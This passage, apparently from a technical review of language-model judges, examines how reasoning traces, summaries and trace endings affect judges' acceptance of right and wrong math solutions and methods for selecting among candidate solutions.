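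Wrong solutions from stronger generators were harder to detect. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Acceptance of correct solutions rose only slightly with the generator's strength.

Shared errors can't easily explain this. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. If it did so by comparing their answers with its own, it would have had to make the same mistake in each of those cases, on problems with open-ended answers. It seems much more likely that it accepted them because of the written solutions. Zhou and colleagues checked nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes and missing answers, and found fewer in those from stronger generators. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, leaving few visible errors for the judge to detect.

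A smaller experiment also suggests that the generator affects how hard flawed answers are to judge. The benchmark *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) pairs correct answers with deliberately flawed ones written by GPT-4o. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 200 of the flawed answers, the new versions were harder for every judge, by 17.8 points on average. GPT-4o had rated the two sets as equally subtle.

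A stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the acceptance rate for correct solutions and the rejection rate for wrong ones, which equals the AUROC for a yes-or-no judge. On math problems that 40–50% of attempts solved, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's ability to solve problems of that difficulty. On problems that 10–30% of attempts solved, it leveled off at around 0.65. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1, so being able to solve a problem is evidently not enough to see what is wrong with someone else's solution.

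With a strong generator, or with very easy or very hard problems, the small judge Qwen2.5-7B was about as useful a filter as GPT-4o, because neither helped much.

### The same answers with and without their traces

Zhou and colleagues always showed the full solution, so their study can't measure how seeing the reasoning affects a judge's verdicts. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by giving a judge the question and final answer, with or without the generator's thinking trace.

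The generators were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Tu and colleagues class three of the ten judges as strong (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1) and the rest as weak (the three Qwen3 models, two Llama models and two GLM-4 models). They drew 500 questions each from GSM8K, MATH-500 and two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. A judge could reply only "certain" or "uncertain", with "certain" meaning it was sure the answer was correct. It could not solve the problem or check the trace in writing, and a rejection may indicate only doubt.

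With the trace, Qwen3-8B, a small judge, accepted nearly all of its own GSM8K answers, right or wrong. It accepted 99.8% of the correct answers, up from 76% without the trace, and 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12. Its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but a judge that accepted everything would have scored 94.0%, because 94% of the answers were correct.

Tu and colleagues therefore also built a balanced set of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B to MATH-500 problems. They report each kind of error as a share of all answers; the table shows these figures converted to acceptance rates. Each arrow goes from the rate when the judge sees only the answer to the rate when it also sees the trace.

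| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89% → 100% | 53% → 84% | 0.68 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% → 100% | 34% → 87% | 0.80 → 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% → 97% | 74% → 70% | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% → 100% | 83% → 87% | 0.59 → 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 93% → 89% | 1% → 9% | 0.96 → 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% → 79% | 70% → 54% | 0.64 → 0.62 |

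Qwen3-14B rejected about two-thirds of the wrong answers when it saw only the answer, but accepted nearly nine in ten when it also saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that a trace can go wrong early and stay coherent afterward, and that weak judges respond to the coherence. In Candidate B's solution to the divisor problem, for example, everything after the missing zero exponents follows correctly.

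Seeing the trace did not make GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally more accepting, but it didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones either. With the trace, Claude accepted fewer wrong answers and also fewer correct ones. Small differences in the table mean little because there were only 70 answers of each kind.

Llama-3.1-8B is the only judge that improved, though its results are hard to trust. With the traces, it accepted 25 wrong answers on the full set of 500 answers, but 49 on the balanced set, which contains only 70 of the full set's wrong answers.

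Better-written traces misled strong judges too. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o accepted about 30% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, with or without the trace. It accepted 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers without the traces and 87% with them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 12% to 63%. DeepSeek-V3.1 made only 22 errors on GSM8K, and GPT-4o accepted five of them without the trace and 16 with it.

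Tu and colleagues also tested whether a model is especially lenient towards reasoning it knows is its own. They had Qwen3-8B answer factual questions and judge each answer immediately afterwards. It accepted 61.4% of its answers, nearly the same as the 61.7% it accepted when it read the same kind of answer and trace as an outside judge. Without the trace, it accepted 53.7%.

### Disrupting the trace

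Tu and colleagues edited the traces but not the answers to find out which features of a trace sway a judge. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, about facts such as the length of the Earth's orbit and the freezing point of water, at the start or the end of the trace. This breaks up the reasoning without adding anything false. They then replaced one or more of these statements with false versions. The questions came from Natural Questions, and Qwen3-8B had answered 44.8% of them correctly. The table shows the share of all answers that each judge accepted.

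| Judge | No trace | Original trace | True statements at start | True statements at end | One of the four false, at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

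A few stray sentences at the start of the trace cancelled its effect on the two Qwen judges, which accepted about as many answers as they did with no trace. Making one of the sentences false had little further effect, and more false sentences did not consistently lower acceptance. These judges therefore seem to respond more to whether the text is coherent than to whether every statement in it is true. The same sentences had less effect at the end of the trace, even though they were closer to the answer.

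The strong judges reacted most to the disrupted traces. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected almost every answer that came with one, including nearly all the correct answers, so its verdicts depended on the quality of the text and hardly at all on whether the answer was right. But the edit is crude. A judge may take unrelated facts about oceans and bones as a sign that the generator malfunctioned, which is different from noticing a gap in an argument.

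### A lower bar or a better eye

A trace could change a judge's verdicts by helping it tell right answers from wrong ones, or by making it more willing to accept any answer. The AUROC figures above don't fully separate these two effects, because when a judge says only yes or no, AUROC equals (1 + TAR − FAR) / 2, which also changes if the judge merely becomes more lenient or strict.

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to human perception, offers a way to separate them. It treats the judge as forming an impression of how right each answer looks and accepting those above a threshold. Discriminability, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means a more lenient judge. If *z* converts a rate into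 a position on the normal curve, then

*d*′ = *z*(TAR) − *z*(FAR) and criterion = −½ [*z*(TAR) + *z*(FAR)].

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the explanation of 80–100 words. Without an explanation, the judges accepted an average of 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong ones. With the generator's chain of thought, they accepted 88.3% and 71.4%.

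These averages give a *d*′ of 0.54 without the explanation and 0.63 with it, while the criterion drops from −0.46 to −0.88. When Cai and colleagues analyzed each judge separately, they found that the criterion fell by 0.45 on average, with no clear change in *d*′. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike. This shift barely shows in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points because the extra correct answers the judges accepted made up for most of the extra wrong ones.

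An explanation had to support the answer to make judges more lenient. Generic filler text made judges slightly stricter, and a chain of thought borrowed from another question made all 14 judges much stricter. An explanation written to persuade was no more persuasive on average than a plain one. Not every judge became more lenient. With an explanation, GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so the explanation helped it tell them apart.

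Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from accepting wrong ones. Cai and colleagues made wrong answers to easy questions that the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time. The judges rejected 84% of these wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one. The explanations would not have affected a judge that only compared each answer with its own.

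Tu and colleagues don't report *d*′, but their acceptance rates for Natural Questions are enough to calculate it. The table uses Qwen3-8B's answers, 23.2% of which were correct. The arrows again point from the value without the trace to the value with it.

| Judge | Accuracy | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
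| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → 0.64 |

The calculation suggests that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate because they became stricter, which raises accuracy when three-quarters of the answers are wrong, and that neither became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They may have found real errors in some traces, but they also began rejecting many correct answers. This explains the higher accuracy more simply than Tu and colleagues do, who take it as a sign that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence.

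With the traces, the Qwen judges certainly became more lenient on the balanced MATH-500 set, but how much discrimination they lost, if any, is uncertain. *d*′ can't resolve this because they accepted all 70 correct answers, and a rate of 100% has no finite *z*.

The difference matters because leniency is easier to correct than poor discrimination. A yes-or-no judge has no threshold to raise, though, so its user can only change the prompt. Cai and colleagues found that telling judges to be conservative raised their rejection rate for wrong answers by a quarter, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. The results varied widely between judges, and the conservative instruction raised one judge's rate by 23 points but slightly lowered another's.

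Prompts can also make a judge lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge whose prompt contained mostly examples of accepted answers accepted far more answers but agreed no better with human graders. This inflated the measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points.

### Whether the trace should count

Tu and colleagues ask whether a reasoning trace should influence the verdict. In their prompt, they ask the judge only whether the final answer is correct. A judge that followed the prompt strictly would give the same verdict with or without the trace, since the answer is the same. But a judge that isn't sure of the answer can reasonably treat sound reasoning as evidence that the answer is correct.

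They point out that this evidence is lopsided, because correct reasoning usually leads to a correct answer but flawed reasoning doesn't always lead to a wrong one. Developers mostly train thinking models to get the final answer right, without checking the steps, so a model can learn to reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Candidate C in the divisor problem reached its answer this way. Traces like C's may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more correct MATH-500 answers when it saw the reasoning, although Tu and colleagues didn't check whether those traces contained mistakes.

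They also doubt that a judge can assess the reasoning if it can't tell whether the answer is right. Checking the reasoning means verifying many steps and catching subtle errors, which they consider harder than judging a single answer. If so, small judges get the least help from seeing the reasoning, even though they need it more than larger judges do.

That argument doesn't always hold, because some checks are much easier than solving the problem. Chen and colleagues leave such cases out of their model for this reason, giving the examples of checking units, a boundary condition or one step of a proof. A judge that couldn't count the divisors of 72 might still notice that candidate B leaves out the odd divisors.

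Tu and colleagues' experiment can't show how often judges manage this, because the judges gave one-word verdicts and couldn't work through the steps. The judges in Zhou and colleagues' study could, and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions.

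## Choosing among several candidates from summaries or full traces

A judge that accepts almost every solution can still be useful for picking the best of several. It no longer needs a threshold for acceptance, which it might set too low, and comparing the candidates can help it find the step where one of them went wrong.

### How generative selection works

In generative selection, a generator model writes *N* solutions to the same problem, and a program numbers them and puts them into one prompt. A judge, which may be the same model, compares the solutions in writing and ends with the number of the one it selects.

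The usual alternative is majority voting, in which a program counts the boxed answers and returns the most common one. It needs no judge and works well when correct solutions give the same answer and wrong ones give many different answers. It fails when most candidates make the same mistake.

Suppose eight candidates count the divisors of 72. Five leave out the zero exponents, as candidate B did, and answer 6. The other three answer 12, so majority voting returns 6. A judge that reads summaries can see that the two groups disagree about how many choices each exponent has. It can then rule out the five candidates by testing the divisor 1, which their method misses because 1 has no factor of 2 or 3. A judge that saw only the boxed answers would have to count the divisors itself.

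A selector's accuracy cannot exceed pass@*N*, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. A selector is worth using only if it is more accurate than majority voting.

### GenSelect and the AIMO-2 system

The method comes from *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025), which describes the models a team at Nvidia used to win the AI Mathematical Olympiad's second progress prize. Their entry solved 34 of 50 problems at the level of national olympiads. The team had also trained models to select among candidates, but left selection out of the entry because of the contest's time limits.

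*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) tested selection with models that had no special training for it. QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to each of 256 problems from AIME and HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament). For each problem, it then picked the best solution from each of four groups of 16, and the best of those four. Its instructions were to group the solutions by final answer, look for contradictions, discard solutions with clear errors and compare the rest.

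| Method | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scores each candidate separately | 66.8% |
| Majority voting | 68.4% |
| QwQ-32B judges each candidate separately | 69.1% |
| QwQ-32B selects, one run | 72.1% |
| QwQ-32B selects, eight runs and a vote | 73.4% |
| At least one of 64 candidates correct | 85.2% |

In the best case, selection solved 13 more problems than majority voting, which had missed 43 that a perfect selector would have solved. The gains came mostly on HMMT, the harder contest. In a version with 32 runs, selection solved 12 more problems than majority voting on HMMT, one more on AIME 2024 and one fewer on AIME 2025.

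Group size had little effect on accuracy. QwQ scored 72.1% in a single run whether it compared candidates in pairs or 16 at a time, though pairs took six rounds instead of two. For QwQ, selection was also a better use of computing power than sampling more solutions. With 16 solutions and 16 selection runs, it reached 71.9%, against 68.0% for a majority vote over 32 solutions. For the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528, sampling more solutions worked slightly better when the computing budget was small.

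The prompt's first instruction has the judge count votes, so part of its success may come from majority voting. The judge must also be doing something else, since it outperforms majority voting alone.

### Summaries in place of traces

In all of these results, the judge read summaries. Toshniwal and colleagues chose summaries because they found no significant benefit from full reasoning traces in their initial experiments. They also found that new summaries written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct worked modestly better than the write-ups QwQ produced after its own thinking.

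The main text gives no figures for either finding. It also omits how many problems were tested and how many candidates each prompt contained, so a reader can't tell how large a benefit the experiments could have missed.

Full traces could have had quite a large benefit without the team detecting it. Suppose the team used all 256 problems, and summaries and full traces led to different outcomes on 20 of them, with the traces ahead on 14 and the summaries on 6. The traces would then be 3 percentage points better overall. A sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, yields *p* ≈ 0.12, so the team would rightly report no significant benefit. Yet 3 points is more than half of GenSelect's lead over majority voting. To show that summaries and traces work equally well, the team would need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude differences of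 that size.

Full traces may also have been at a disadvantage because of their length. On the same 256 problems, solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model that Moshkov and colleagues trained averaged 11,200 tokens. Three traces of that length would fill 33,600 of the 40,960 tokens in QwQ's context, leaving about 7,000 for the comparison. If the judge in the initial experiments was QwQ, it could have compared only a few traces at once, and full traces might have helped it more with a longer context.

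The quality of the summary matters too. Moshkov and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's own summaries could be very short and sometimes gave only the final answer. A summary like that gives a judge no more information than the boxed answer. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write four new summaries of each solution, each up to 2,048 tokens long. They discarded any summary whose answer differed from the original's and kept the longest of the rest. Then they trained their own models on solutions that ended with these summaries, so that the models would write good ones unaided.

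GenSelect's newly written summaries are supposed to keep the generator's backtracking and self-checks, so a judge might see that a candidate solution switched between 6 and 12 before ending on one of them. But the summarizer could also correct an error without saying so, and a filter that compares only final answers wouldn't catch this.

The summarizer still has to read each full trace once to write a new summary, but the judge then has less to read. In eight runs of GenSelect's tournament, the judge reads each candidate's summary, rather than its full trace, at least eight times.

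*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) gives figures for a similar substitution in a different task. A model answered questions that require facts from several passages, given either its own reasoning trace or a list of the supporting sentences. With the list, the share of exactly correct answers differed by at most 1.5 points on one dataset and was 2.2 to 2.7 points higher on another. The experimenters built the list from annotations that marked the relevant sentences, but someone summarizing a math solution has no such guide to which steps matter.

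### Training small models to select

To train their selectors, Moshkov and colleagues had QwQ-32B compare groups of 2 to 16 summaries, with at least one correct and one wrong solution in each group. They kept the 565,000 comparisons in which QwQ chose a correct solution. They also condensed QwQ's comparisons so that the selectors would write a short assessment instead of a long trace. This lowered accuracy by 1–2%, but because the change only shortened what the selectors write, it doesn't show how much of each candidate they need to read.

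The next table gives their results on 196 HMMT problems, so one percentage point is about two problems. The generators could run Python code while solving.

| Generator | Majority vote of 64 | Generator selects from its own solutions | 32-billion-parameter model selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 60.7% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| 7 billion | 66.3% | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| 14 billion | 70.9% | 72.4% | 71.9% |

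The 1.5-billion-parameter judge scores within about one problem of a judge 20 times its size. But neither does much better than majority voting, and each final answer is a vote over 64 selections, which would cancel out many of a weak judge's mistakes.

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of imitation to train Qwen3-1.7B to pick correct solutions. They took 37,000 problems that the model solved less than half the time and gave it 2 to 16 of its own solutions to each. At least one and at most half of the solutions in each set were correct. They rewarded the model whenever it picked a correct one.

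The judge almost certainly read short write-ups rather than full traces, although the prompt refers only to "solutions". The generator must have had thinking on, because it scored 45% on AIME 2024, well above the 27% that the larger Qwen3-4B gets with thinking off. Its thinking traces average more than 15,000 tokens on that contest, and the team discarded prompts of more than 16,000 tokens, so even two full traces of that length would not have fit.

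At test time, each judge chose among eight candidates. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 have 30 problems each, and the selection scores are averages over eight runs.

| Generator and contest | Majority vote | 1.7B judge, untrained | 1.7B judge, trained | 8B judge, untrained | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 52.6% | 38.3% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HMMT 2025 | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 53.3% |
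| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 72.6% | 63.8% | 73.3% | 72.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 50.0% | 42.9% | 55.4% | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 72.9% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 50.0% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 55.8% | 56.7% |

The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge did little better than a random choice, which would score 37.9% in the first row and 25.0% in the second. After training, it did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter judge. Since the candidates were the same, the untrained judge must have failed to use information it already had, so full traces might not have helped.

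It is less clear which information the trained judge uses. The team concludes that the judge learned a notion of solution quality that carries over to stronger generators. But on AIME it beats majority voting by only one or two points, about half a problem, and a judge that had mostly learned to count answers might do the same. On HMMT it leads by two to three problems, which counting answers can't explain.

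The team's programming experiments help separate the two explanations, because programs have no boxed answers to count. Training on math selection raised the small judge's score on programming problems from 34.7% to 36.5%, so it learned something besides counting. A judge trained only on programs scored 44.6% on the AIME problems in the first row. It beat the untrained judge but fell well below majority voting, so counting probably accounts for much of the math-trained judge's success.

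### Comparing two at a time

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own solutions in two ways. In independent scoring, the model rates each solution from 1 to 10 and picks the highest-rated one. In pairwise verification, it reads two solutions at once and rates both.

Independent ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of its 16 programs a 10, although only four were correct, and it ended up with one that was too slow. Reasoning traces encouraged the same leniency in single-candidate judges. When a judge compares two candidates, being equally lenient toward both doesn't affect which one it prefers.

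Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, too many to compare cheaply, so *V1* makes only 16, 32 or 48 comparisons. In the first phase every candidate meets at least two opponents, budget permitting. In the second, the program ranks the candidates and pairs close neighbors, preferably ones that haven't met, much as a Swiss-system chess tournament does. A candidate's score is its weighted share of wins. If the two ratings are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the comparison has the weight

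*w* = max(|*r*₁ − *r*₂| / 9, 0.1).

Suppose A beats B by 9 to 3 and loses to C by 7 to 8. The win has a weight of 6/9 and the loss 1/9, so A's score is 6/7, or 0.86. An unweighted count would give 0.5.

With 16 candidates per problem, pairwise verification beat independent scoring on HMMT 2025 by 6.7 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and by 10 points for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. HMMT 2025 has 30 problems, so these gains amount to two and three more correct answers. On larger programming benchmarks, the reported gains were between four and nine points. In GenSelect, QwQ also did better when it compared candidates than when it judged each one separately.

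Singh and colleagues set majority voting aside because it requires matching answers automatically, which doesn't work for code and many other outputs. It might still do as well as the tournament on HMMT, since math answers can be matched this way.

The verifier reads different material depending on the task. For programming problems, it gets the code but not the reasoning behind it. In a test on repairing real software, it gets a description of the bug and the proposed change. For math, the prompt has a space for each solution, but the verifier must grade only the final answer. It may use any reasoning included there only to decide whether that answer is trustworthy, and must give no credit for rigor.

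For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the math solution is also the full trace. For GPT-OSS-20B, it is unclear from the prompt whether the solution includes the thinking. *V1* therefore shows that a model can choose between programs without seeing their traces, but a program, unlike a boxed answer, is a complete method that a judge can check step by step.

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write and compare programs at the same time. At first the model learned to give every program a middling rating, which avoided large errors but was not useful. They fixed this by rewarding only ratings close to the correct end of the scale. On one programming benchmark, the model trained on pairs reached 53.9%, compared with 47.4% for one trained to score programs independently.

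### Reading the generator's hidden states

A judge can also use the generator's internal computations instead of its text. As a language model processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it uses to predict the next token. In *TrajSelector*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to score reasoning traces from the hidden states of the generator, Qwen3-8B.

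Their program splits the thinking trace into steps at the blank lines and takes the hidden state at the last token of each step. The small model reads this sequence and estimates the probability that each step is right. The candidate's score is the average of these probabilities, and the highest-scoring candidate is chosen.

Yu and colleagues had no labels for individual steps, so they labeled every step right or wrong according to the final answer. In the divisor example, all of candidate C's steps would count as right, including the two mistakes, while B's correct factorization would count as wrong. To reduce the effect of such wrong labels, they added a third category, called a buffer, for steps the scorer finds doubtful. Training pushes *p*(right) + *p*(buffer) toward 1 for a trace with a correct answer, and *p*(wrong) + *p*(buffer) toward 1 for a trace with a wrong answer.

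With 32 candidates for each of 260 competition problems, TrajSelector solved 137, majority voting 124 and random selection 104. At least one candidate was correct for 168 of the problems. Yu and colleagues also tried seven larger reward models, most with about 7 billion parameters, that score the written reasoning. Only one of them beat majority voting, and it solved just three more problems.

But the experiment doesn't show that hidden states contain more useful information than the text, because the other scorers also had different training data. Yu and colleagues trained TrajSelector on Qwen3-8B's own traces and capped them at 10,000 tokens in both training and testing. The model averages more than 15,000 tokens on AIME 2024, so many traces must have stopped before reaching an answer. Recognizing unfinished traces may explain some of TrajSelector's lead over the other scorers, but probably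 not its lead over majority voting, which normally doesn't count traces without an answer.

This approach requires access to the generator's internals, which closed-model providers don't offer. It also ties the scorer to one generator, whereas a judge that reads text can assess solutions from any model.

### A judge that reads every trace

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) makes the strongest case for showing the judge all the traces. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Land's system collects up to 29 candidates from three commercial models. Three GPT-5.2 judges each read all the traces in one prompt and propose two answers, the number of guesses the benchmark allows.

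The judges solved seven more of the 167 test grids than a system that guesses the two most common answers. On one puzzle, 12 candidates gave the same wrong grid, eight gave another wrong grid, and only one was right. The candidates agreed on the main rule and differed only over what happens at the edge of the grid, so the judges used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. A judge that must pick a single math solution can't do this.

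Land credits the traces for these gains but lists a comparison of traces with outputs alone among the experiments that were too expensive to run. That comparison would be one of the cheaper experiments on the list because it could reuse the existing candidates. Judging accounted for $309 of the public test run's $2,390 cost.

The traces are also short for full traces, at about 1,000 to 2,800 tokens for each of 29 candidates in a prompt of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens. That is close to the 2,048 tokens that Moshkov and colleagues allowed for a summary. Land's prompt asked the text-based solvers to explain their thinking in enough detail for someone to reconstruct the solution. As a result, much of what the judges read resembles a good summary. The code-based candidates came with their programs and, where available, the results of running them.

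A rough way to compare the systems is by how much of the gap between majority voting and a perfect selector each one closed. The row for the trained small judge averages results from three generators on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Judge | What it reads | Majority vote | Judge's choice | Perfect selector | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, eight runs | Fresh summaries | 68.4% | 73.4% | 85.2% | 30% |
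| Trained Qwen3-1.7B | Probably write-ups | 61.6% | 65.0% | 71.9% | 34% |
| TrajSelector, 0.6B | Hidden states from the whole trace | 47.7% | 52.7% | 64.6% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, three judges | Explanations, programs and tool results | 71.9% | 76.0% | 86.2% | 29% |

The close agreement is probably a coincidence, because the problems, generators and numbers of candidates all differ. TrajSelector is the only one of the four that certainly covers the whole trace, so it might stand out if the full trace gave a judge a large advantage. It doesn't, but it is also by far the smallest judge in the table that had to interpret so much text.

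## How much the end of a reasoning trace reveals

A terminal window, the last part of a reasoning trace, takes less compute to read than the full trace and, unlike a fresh summary, doesn't need another model to write it. Whether it gives a judge enough information depends on the task. For answer recovery, which means finding out which answer a trace reaches, the last few lines are the obvious place to look. Deciding whether that answer is right is harder, because any mistake may be thousands of tokens earlier.

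### Recovering the answer from part of a trace

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, compared the beginnings and ends of traces from four thinking models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. From each model they took 120 traces that had reached the right answer to a MATH-500 problem. A program split the thinking into steps at blank lines and before words such as "So" and "Wait". A language model then received the problem with part of the trace and had to give the final answer. That part made up 5% to 95% of the steps and came from the beginning, middle, end or random places.

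The last 5% of a QwQ-32B trace, about three steps out of 55, was enough to recover the answer every time. Endings of DeepSeek-R1 traces gave the right answer at least 96% of the time. Beginnings were much less useful, since the model had to see at least half of the trace to get 75–85% of the answers right. Middle and random parts fell in between.

### What the position test can't show

All the traces in the test were correct, so it measures how well answers can be recovered, but not how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a judge gets the endings of 100 right traces and 100 wrong ones, and each ending repeats the trace's answer. The judge can recover all 200 answers without learning which 100 are right, which leaves it little better off than a judge that sees only the boxed answers. Zhai and colleagues didn't need wrong traces because they were studying how much of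 a successful trace is redundant.

They also don't report how often the model answers correctly with no trace at all. Their prompts include the problem, so the model may have worked out some of the recovered answers itself. Another of their experiments suggests that this happens often. They cut each correct trace short and made the generator answer at once. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough to get the right answer for at least half of the traces. On one seating problem, DeepSeek-R1 needed only the first of its trace's 141 steps, which just set up an inclusion–exclusion count. The model must have worked out the rest or remembered the answer. The MATH problems have been online since 2021, so it may have seen them in training.

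The missing control matters less for the comparison between beginnings and ends. The model had the problem in both cases, so its ability to solve the problem itself can't explain why endings did better. If the model scored only 75–85% with the first half of a trace, it would probably have scored no higher with no trace. By this reasoning, at least 15–25% of the answers it recovered from QwQ's endings must have come from the text.

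It is also unclear which model did the reading. In their main experiment, Zhai and colleagues measured how much of a trace, from the beginning, the generator and GPT-4o-mini each needed before first giving the right answer.

| Generator | Share needed by the generator itself | Share needed by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39% | 48% |
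| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 9% | 69% |

The reader in the position test was probably GPT-4o-mini, because the beginnings of the traces should have scored much higher if QwQ had been reading its own. Using a separate reader would make the test more relevant to judging, where the judge is usually a different model from the generator.

A cleaner test would withhold the problem. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses two prompts that tell a model to follow a trace and return the answer it leads to, one with the question and one without. Using the prompt without the question on only the endings of traces would show what the text alone reveals. To measure how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, an experimenter would also need the endings of both right and wrong traces for the same problem.

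The results may not carry over to harder problems either. The generators had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and a trace that runs out of tokens seldom counts as correct. The test therefore leaves out most traces as long as those Qwen3-4B writes on AIME, which average more than twice that limit.

### When the answer becomes fixed

In most long traces, the generator reaches its final answer well before the end. A window covering only the end of the trace therefore leaves out the reasoning that led to the answer, which might have helped a judge.

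In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) measured when the answer becomes fixed in traces from Qwen3.5-9B, which is slightly larger than the small models. Lorup interrupted the trace every 2,048 thinking tokens and made the model state an answer. The answer counts as fixed from the first interruption after which every forced answer matches the trace's final answer.

Suppose a trace on the divisor problem runs to 10,000 tokens and ends with 12. If the four forced answers are 6, 12, 12 and 12, the answer is fixed at 4,096 tokens, and 59% of the thinking comes later. If they are 6, 12, 6 and 12, the answer is not fixed until 8,192 tokens, and 18% of the thinking comes later. This measure is stricter than the one in the table above, which takes the first right answer even if the model later gives a different one.

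Lorup used a hard set of 1,276 problems, about half of them mathematics and the rest graduate-level multiple-choice questions. A broader set of 2,275 problems also included logic and code. The model could generate up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. Lorup also searched the reasoning for explicit statements of an answer, such as "the answer is" or a boxed expression, to find the point from which every such statement gave the final answer.

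| | Hard set | Broader set |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking after the answer is fixed, correct traces | 65% | 67% |
| Thinking after the answer is fixed, wrong traces | 59% | 59% |
| Thinking after the answer is fixed, traces that hit the limit | 36% | 53% |
| Traces that state the final answer before they end | 50% | 59% |
| Thinking after that statement, all traces | 8% | 10% |

In half of the traces, the answer was fixed within the first 36% of the thinking. For those traces, a window at the end would have to cover more than 64% of the trace to include any reasoning from before that point, and so would save little compared with the full trace.

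The figures for wrong traces matter most to a judge. The model settled on its wrong answers almost as early as its right ones and then, in Lorup's reading, kept checking them without changing them. The end of a wrong trace may therefore be mostly checks that seem to confirm the answer.

The text rarely shows when the model's answer becomes fixed. On the hard set, the model wrote an average of 8,700 thinking tokens after fixing its answer, but only about 1,300 after first stating the answer it then kept, counting traces with no such statement as zero. Once the model had stated that answer, forced answers matched the final one 95% of the time. These results help explain why the end of a trace is so useful for recovering the answer. They also mean that an outside judge can't easily find the decision and read the steps just before it.

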